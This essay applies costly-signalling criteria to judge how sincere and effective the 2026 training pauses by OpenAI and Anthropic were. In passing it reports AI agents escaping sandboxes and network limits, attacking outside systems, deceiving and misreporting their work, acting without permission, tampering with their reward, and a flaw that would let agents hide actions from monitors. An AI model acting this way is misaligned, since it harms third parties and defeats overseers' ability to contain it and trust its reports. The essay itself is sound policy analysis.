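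The same reasoning applies to a company that wants people to believe it is careful. If being believed is worth B, an action separates sincere companies from insincere ones only when

cost to a sincere company < B < cost to an insincere company

Suppose the benefit B is 100. A safety programme costs 80 to run properly, but an insincere company can run a thinner version that looks the same from outside for 60. Both companies gain, so observers can't use the programme to tell them apart. If a company that makes false claims has a 10 per cent chance of paying a penalty of 1,000, the insincere company's expected cost rises from 60 to 160. The sincere company still pays 80, so it is the only one that gains from the programme.

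The penalty has to be large compared with the reward. In this example it must add more than 40 to the insincere company's cost. If the units were millions of dollars, a single maximum fine under California's SB 53 would add only 1, even if the state caught every false claim. Wrongful penalties can also deter sincere companies. With a 3 per cent chance of wrongful punishment, the sincere company's cost would rise to 110, and it would drop the programme too.

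The reward can also change, since a company about to sell shares has more to gain from a reputation for care. If B rose to 200, the insincere company would profit even after paying the 160, so a sacrifice made shortly before a share sale is weaker evidence than the same sacrifice in a quiet year.

### Seven criteria

A costly signal can reveal that a company is sincere without making anyone safer, just as a degree in Spence's model can signal a worker's ability without improving their work. The criteria below therefore cover both sincerity and effect.

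| Criterion | Question to ask | Evidence that would answer it | How a company can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The practice costs something the company values | What did the company give up? | Dated plans, computing records, lost sales | Present an ordinary delay as a sacrifice |
| It targets the danger named | Which accident does it make less likely, and how? | Tests of the safeguard against that accident | Use "safety" for work on an easier problem |
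| It can stop a release | Who can refuse, and has anyone done so? | A rule written in advance and a product held back under it | Hold back a weak product and call it caution |
| Outsiders can check it | Could someone independent discover that the claim is false? | Reports by evaluators with access and the right to publish | Choose the evaluator, narrow the questions or redact the answers |
| Failures are published | What has the company disclosed that it could have hidden? | Reports that came before a leak or outside discovery | Publish small failures, or a large one just before someone else does |
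| It survived the first time it was expensive | What happened when the rule first hurt? | The rule's wording and the company's conduct before and after | Rewrite the rule shortly before it applies |
| Lobbying agrees with it | Does the company support laws that would require the practice? | Positions on particular bills, political spending | Support regulation in general and oppose each bill |

Cost, survival and lobbying are mainly evidence of whether a company means what it says. A practice's target and its power to stop a release are better evidence of whether it reduces risk. Outside checks and published failures help in judging both sincerity and risk reduction. It would be a mistake to add the criteria in the table into a total score, because an expensive, honest and well-audited programme can still target the wrong kind of accident.

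### What the companies stopped in 2026

The pauses of 2026 are a good test of the criteria because they interrupted the work that developers value most. Most of the details come from the companies' own publications, including OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Period | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
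| April | Anthropic | Changes to its main reinforcement learning environments | About a month |
| July to August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for a large planned run |
| Late July to August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments; outside tests had resumed by 31 August |
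| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days |
| From 28 September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Permanently; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| November to January | Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, as planned |

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge amount of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, when the model is trained on tasks and in simulated settings, both called "environments".

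### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't say how large the cost or delays were. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored. This is better evidence of commitment than the two weeks, because OpenAI has to keep paying for monitoring after training resumes. But the figure is the company's own, and OpenAI warned that the cost varies a lot between jobs.

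The cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to estimate. GPT-6.2 Astra came out between 17 and 47 days after GPT-6.1 would have, depending on the planned date in October. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it planned to keep refining the underlying model. It therefore lost some sales and publicity, but probably not most of what it had spent on training.

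OpenAI also limited access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees selling its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so starting with a few trusted testers may be only a small sacrifice if those testers later become customers.

Anthropic's six-week delay most clearly puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader added that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

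*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter from Tech Trenches, replied that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines. The newsletter acknowledged that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise isn't evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

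The delay also looks smaller given how fast Anthropic is progressing. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a year at that pace would bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the old pace (2 × 46/52). METR warned that the speed-up might not extend to messier tasks, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

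### Whether they targeted the right danger

OpenAI used the summer pause to work on the danger that had caused it. It required stronger isolation for software that models write, and set up its networks so that a single breach would not give an agent access to the internet. It also told staff to stop a suspicious job if they couldn't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert.

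The new measures were tested on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If this was a top-priority alert, staff took about five times as long as the August rule allowed. OpenAI's containment had failed again, but this time its own monitoring detected the failure, whereas OpenAI had learned of the July attack from Hugging Face.

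The case for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also rested on a relevant fault. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes a model that was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, pushed ahead without asking permission, and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. A model that behaves this way could plausibly break out of a test or conceal that it had.

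OpenAI's test results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra are less settled. The company built simulated traps from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. On 8 September, Friar (2026) promoted Astra in *The Work Now Within Reach* as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The next day, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later found that in its own simulations Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain. The tests differed, so both results could be right, but together they don't support a claim as broad as Friar's.

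Anthropic's failures in July had a simpler cause. A third-party test environment had an open internet connection, and Anthropic had relied on that environment as its only layer of protection. Its new measures closely match the accident. It now asks testers to block internet access by default, confirm the block before every evaluation and monitor the model as it works.

The pause in training environments addressed a less obvious cause. Anthropic suspected that models become reckless when training rewards them for cheating, so it deliberately trained one on 80 real environments with this flaw. In cybersecurity simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox, the sealed area meant to contain it, and to attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. The experiment gives a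 reason to think that fixing the environments could help, but Anthropic ran it itself and used an unusually bad set of environments, so it can't show how much danger the ordinary fixes removed.

A serious effort to reduce risk can still overlook a source of it, as Anthropic's earlier work did. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its main training mix and restored them only after fixing them. It was also tightening security across the company. But it had not given the same attention to third-party evaluations, where the accidents it reported in July happened.

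### Who could stop a release

In September, OpenAI held back a flagship model after its safety staff found a fault. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI publicly confirmed the decision. Of the pauses, this is the strongest example of safety tests changing what a company sold.

The evidence would be stronger still if OpenAI had published its standard beforehand. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described GPT-6.1's faults without saying what standard the model had to meet, so outsiders can't check whether GPT-6.2 met the same one. Customers also don't want an agent that misreports its work, so a company that cared only about sales might have held the model back too. But GPT-6.1 was better at finishing difficult tasks, which would have appealed to buyers.

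A high danger rating does not automatically stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity, after deciding that the safeguards were sufficient. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was also rated Critical and was OpenAI's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters. Releasing a dangerous model with enough protection can be reasonable, but OpenAI both sets the threshold and decides when the protection is enough.

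Anthropic's pauses affected testing and training more than products. The new pretraining delay could hold up a future release, but it has not yet stopped the release of any finished model.

### What outsiders could check

A pause in AI training can end weeks before the public learns of it. According to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted training on 1 October.

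METR and Redwood Research had published a pilot review of OpenAI's systems the day before that announcement. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The review did not settle whether OpenAI's claim was true, but it was useful because it made the claim easier to question.

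METR had more access at Anthropic, where it studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. But METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up research would help others go faster.

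The six-week delay is harder to check than either company's security measures. Outsiders never saw the original start date, and Anthropic decides when the work that justifies the delay is complete. Tech Trenches points to one useful piece of evidence, Anthropic's earlier disclosure of a delay of "more than a month" in its 26 October filing for its share sale. Because a false statement there could lead to lawsuits, Tech Trenches believed that Anthropic had moved something, though not necessarily by the dates it gave.

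Developers could make such claims easier to test by publishing more about their training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the trend in his company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He proposed that developers agree on limits and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's curve and discussed the measure's advantages and drawbacks. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterward, so a company could stay within the limit and still use that stage to make its models more capable. Someone outside the company would also have to verify the numbers.

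### What the companies admitted

OpenAI disclosed Astra's possible danger quickly. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But it didn't discover everything itself, since the evaluator Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites, according to the Associated Press.

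Anthropic reported its own breaches on 30 July, but it had started looking for them only a week earlier, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In a congressional letter, Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the first breach occurred in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Given this timing, the office questioned whether Anthropic would ever have caught the breaches on its own.

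Anthropic's later admissions count for more. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not warned it of such severe misalignment. Its August risk report also revealed a failure unrelated to the breaches. For about 11 months, the company had run contractors' chats without the filters meant to stop a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reported this in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic could probably have kept this quiet for longer, though the report doesn't prove that the company has disclosed every serious failure.

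### What lasted and what the companies asked of governments

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. The article also noted that Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause that February. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI paused in September for the second time in three months. OpenAI knew by then that pausing was expensive, so the second pause is some evidence that the first was more than signalling.

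Both pauses were short, however. The September one lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI used the time to have AI agents attack its containment and to fix the weaknesses they found. It would have faced a harder decision if the repairs had taken six months.

Anthropic's new standard for alignment and security hasn't faced such a decision either. It will be tested if the work is unfinished in January and a competitor is about to release a better model. Anthropic has also promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research during the 14 days after training it. The promise exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies, so the company could weaken the rule without changing its wording.

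Anthropic's lobbying position matches its practice quite closely. Amodei wants Congress to impose a similar waiting period of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, which would bind Anthropic for much longer than its voluntary rule does. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's other proposals, including testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Asking for these laws carries little risk for Anthropic while the president opposes them, so supporting a specific bill that could pass would be better evidence.

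Some critics think Amodei's position is consistent but too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called it a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. He wanted developers to pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiated. If he is right, a sincere six-week delay could still be far too short.

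OpenAI's position is harder to judge. The Associated Press reported that its representatives said they had talked to Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development. The company also now calls for mandatory rules. But its president's personal donations helped pay for the campaign against the legislator who wrote New York's AI law, which is evidence against OpenAI's consistency, though not conclusive.

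### Two readings of the pauses

On the favourable reading, the companies gave up time in a close race because they thought their safeguards were inadequate, even though no law required it and their rivals could keep training. On the sceptical reading, they had just suffered embarrassing failures and had to repair their systems before they could safely continue. Stopping would then be the right thing to do, but not what people would normally call a sacrifice, much like a factory shutting a production line after a fire.

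A pause is stronger evidence that a company is careful when nobody outside knows about the problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 95 per cent of careful companies and 80 per cent of careless ones would pause after a public accident, a pause raises the chance that the company is careful from 50 to only 54 per cent (95 / 175). If 70 per cent of careful companies and 10 per cent of careless ones would pause over a problem unknown to outsiders, a pause raises the chance to 88 per cent (70 / 80).

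By this reasoning, the summer pauses are weak evidence of unusual restraint. OpenAI stopped after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic stopped after finding breaches of its own in a review that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because the public had not used the model and did not know about its faults. But the decision came soon after OpenAI disclosed the September escape, when releasing a less obedient model would have looked especially reckless. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its share listing until next year.

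Anthropic has the best claim to having acted early. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of cheating, and the April freeze came before it knew of any breach. But it described both actions in the August post, after the incidents, so confirming the dates and reasons would require its internal records. Amodei says the six-week delay was not a response to any incident either, but it followed a summer in which investors, politicians and the company's own staff had asked about safety.

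Several facts would help to decide between the two readings:

- The training and release schedules from before the incidents would show how much time each company really gave up.
- Computing records would show whether the idle chips went to safety work or to other projects that made models more capable.
- Internal messages would show who proposed each pause, and whether they did so before or after the company expected publicity.
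- Records of requests to restart early would show whether safety staff had refused any of them.

If the July schedule already included a two-week gap for maintenance, for example, OpenAI's first pause would have required very little sacrifice. The favourable reading would be much stronger if safety staff turned down repeated requests to restart and the company lost a large contract as a result. An outside evaluator could find out whether either of these things happened without publishing any technical secrets.

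### Where the criteria conflict or fail

The authority to stop a release would not have prevented the year's worst incidents, which happened in testing. OpenAI could refuse to sell a dangerous model and still use it internally for months. Someone also needs the authority to stop the training, testing and internal use of agents that can attack other systems.

Outside checking can conflict with reducing the danger. If McCandlish is right, the evidence that would prove METR's conclusions would also help rivals speed up their research. A second evaluator with the same access could check the conclusions confidentially, but the public would have to trust two groups instead of examining the evidence.

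Cost can make a company's risk reduction look larger or smaller than it is. A company could leave thousands of chips idle for two months and restart with every flaw still in place, which would show only that it could afford the pause. A developer that had contained its agents properly from the beginning would have no pause to announce, so critics who look for visible sacrifices could give it less credit than a careless competitor that spent heavily on repairs.

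A rule that survives is not always a good one. As developers learn more about their models, they should sometimes change a safeguard that has become expensive and does little. A company that does this should publish its evidence and let an independent reviewer compare the old and new safeguards, preferably before the old one would have stopped a product.

Some useful measures take almost no effort. Before one of the July breaches, the models were told that they had no internet access, although they did. Anthropic thinks this may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real. It now tells evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". An insincere company could change that sentence as easily as a sincere one, so the change doesn't signal sincerity. Evaluators can still run the same test with each wording to find out whether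 the change makes models safer.
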